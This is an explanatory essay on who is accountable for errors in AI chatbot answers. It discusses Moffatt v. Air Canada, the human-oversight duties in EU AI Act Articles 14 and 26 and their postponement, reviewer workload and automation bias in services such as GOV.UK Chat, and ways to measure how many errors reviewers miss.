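In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The reply linked to another page on the site, which said that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and Air Canada refused him a refund.

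In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot, and that Moffatt, the customer, could have found the correct rule through the chatbot's link. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or in a chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another, or how Moffatt could have known which part was right.

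The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used retrieval or a language model. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case concerned a business and its customer, so a court might treat a government service differently, especially one with a warning beside each answer.

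Its reasoning still applies to the question of who should check a chatbot's answers. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have tested the chatbot against it once, on behalf of all customers. Without that test, each customer would have had to find the same error. A link to the source helps careful users, but the organisation that writes the rules can check the answer with far less effort.

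### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers (the organisations that develop a system or have it developed under their own name) must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system.

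Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

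Whether an answer service is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The Act's list includes systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for essential benefits or services, and systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law. The same research tool would normally fall outside the list when a lawyer uses it for a client. A medical answer tool that is not on the list can still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

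A chatbot that only explains published guidance would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if people make important decisions based on its answers. A tool that tells a benefits officer whether an applicant qualifies probably would be. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people. GOV.UK Chat and MyCity serve places outside the EU, so the Act is relevant here as a model for oversight rather than as binding law.

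The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products such as medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Whether a named reviewer can find the errors

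Critics of rules like these object that a named reviewer may take the blame for errors without being able to find them. GOV.UK Chat's workload supports this objection if the reviewer is supposed to check every answer. The service handled 15,000 questions over seven weeks before its official launch. At five minutes each, reviewing them would have taken 1,250 hours, enough work for about five full-time staff over that period. Users receive an answer in about 11 seconds, so the reviews would also have come too late to protect them.

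Having enough time would not fully solve the problem. The second International AI Safety Report found that people follow incorrect automated advice because they miss signs of error or trust the system's judgment more than their own, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Experiments on overreliance among ordinary readers have had similar results.

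Professional experience may not prevent this. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating the Efficacy and User Reliance on RAG Model Outputs*, Sobha (2024) studied policy experts at the Dutch finance ministry. They used a simple retrieval tool called DoRA to summarise or compare documents in two sessions four weeks apart. At the time of the second session, a control group did the same kind of work by hand. Other participants then rated the texts on nine qualities, including accuracy and completeness.

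The texts written with DoRA were not as good as those written by hand, although they did well on structure, spelling and grammar. The experts were still satisfied with the tool's efficiency and relied on it more in the second session. Sobha measured reliance with indicators such as session length, the number of messages and the similarity between texts.

The increase could partly reflect skill, since people who have learned to give better instructions have less to rewrite. Only the group with the tool did the task twice, so the study cannot separate growing trust from growing familiarity with the work. The study also tested an early prototype, in 2024. The result is still a reason for organisations that depend on reviewers to keep measuring their performance after the first few weeks.

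An organisation can estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting known errors among the answers they check. Suppose a reviewer finds 12 of 40 planted errors, or 30%, and marks 3% of the ordinary answers as wrong. The true error rate is then probably closer to 10%, provided that the planted errors are about as hard to find as the real ones. Without such a test, the organisation might report the 3% and later blame the reviewer for the errors that were missed.

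Article 26 partly answers the objection by requiring that reviewers have competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who has no time to open the sources, or whose warnings nobody acts on, does not have that support. But neither article requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers find, so a deployer could satisfy the wording with a trained reviewer who misses most of them.

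The objection is weaker against naming a person who makes decisions about the service, because that person only has to act on what reviewers, users and outsiders report, not find each error. In New York, The Markup had already found and published the chatbot's errors. Adams knew about them and chose to leave the chatbot online, a decision that no reviewer of individual answers could have made.
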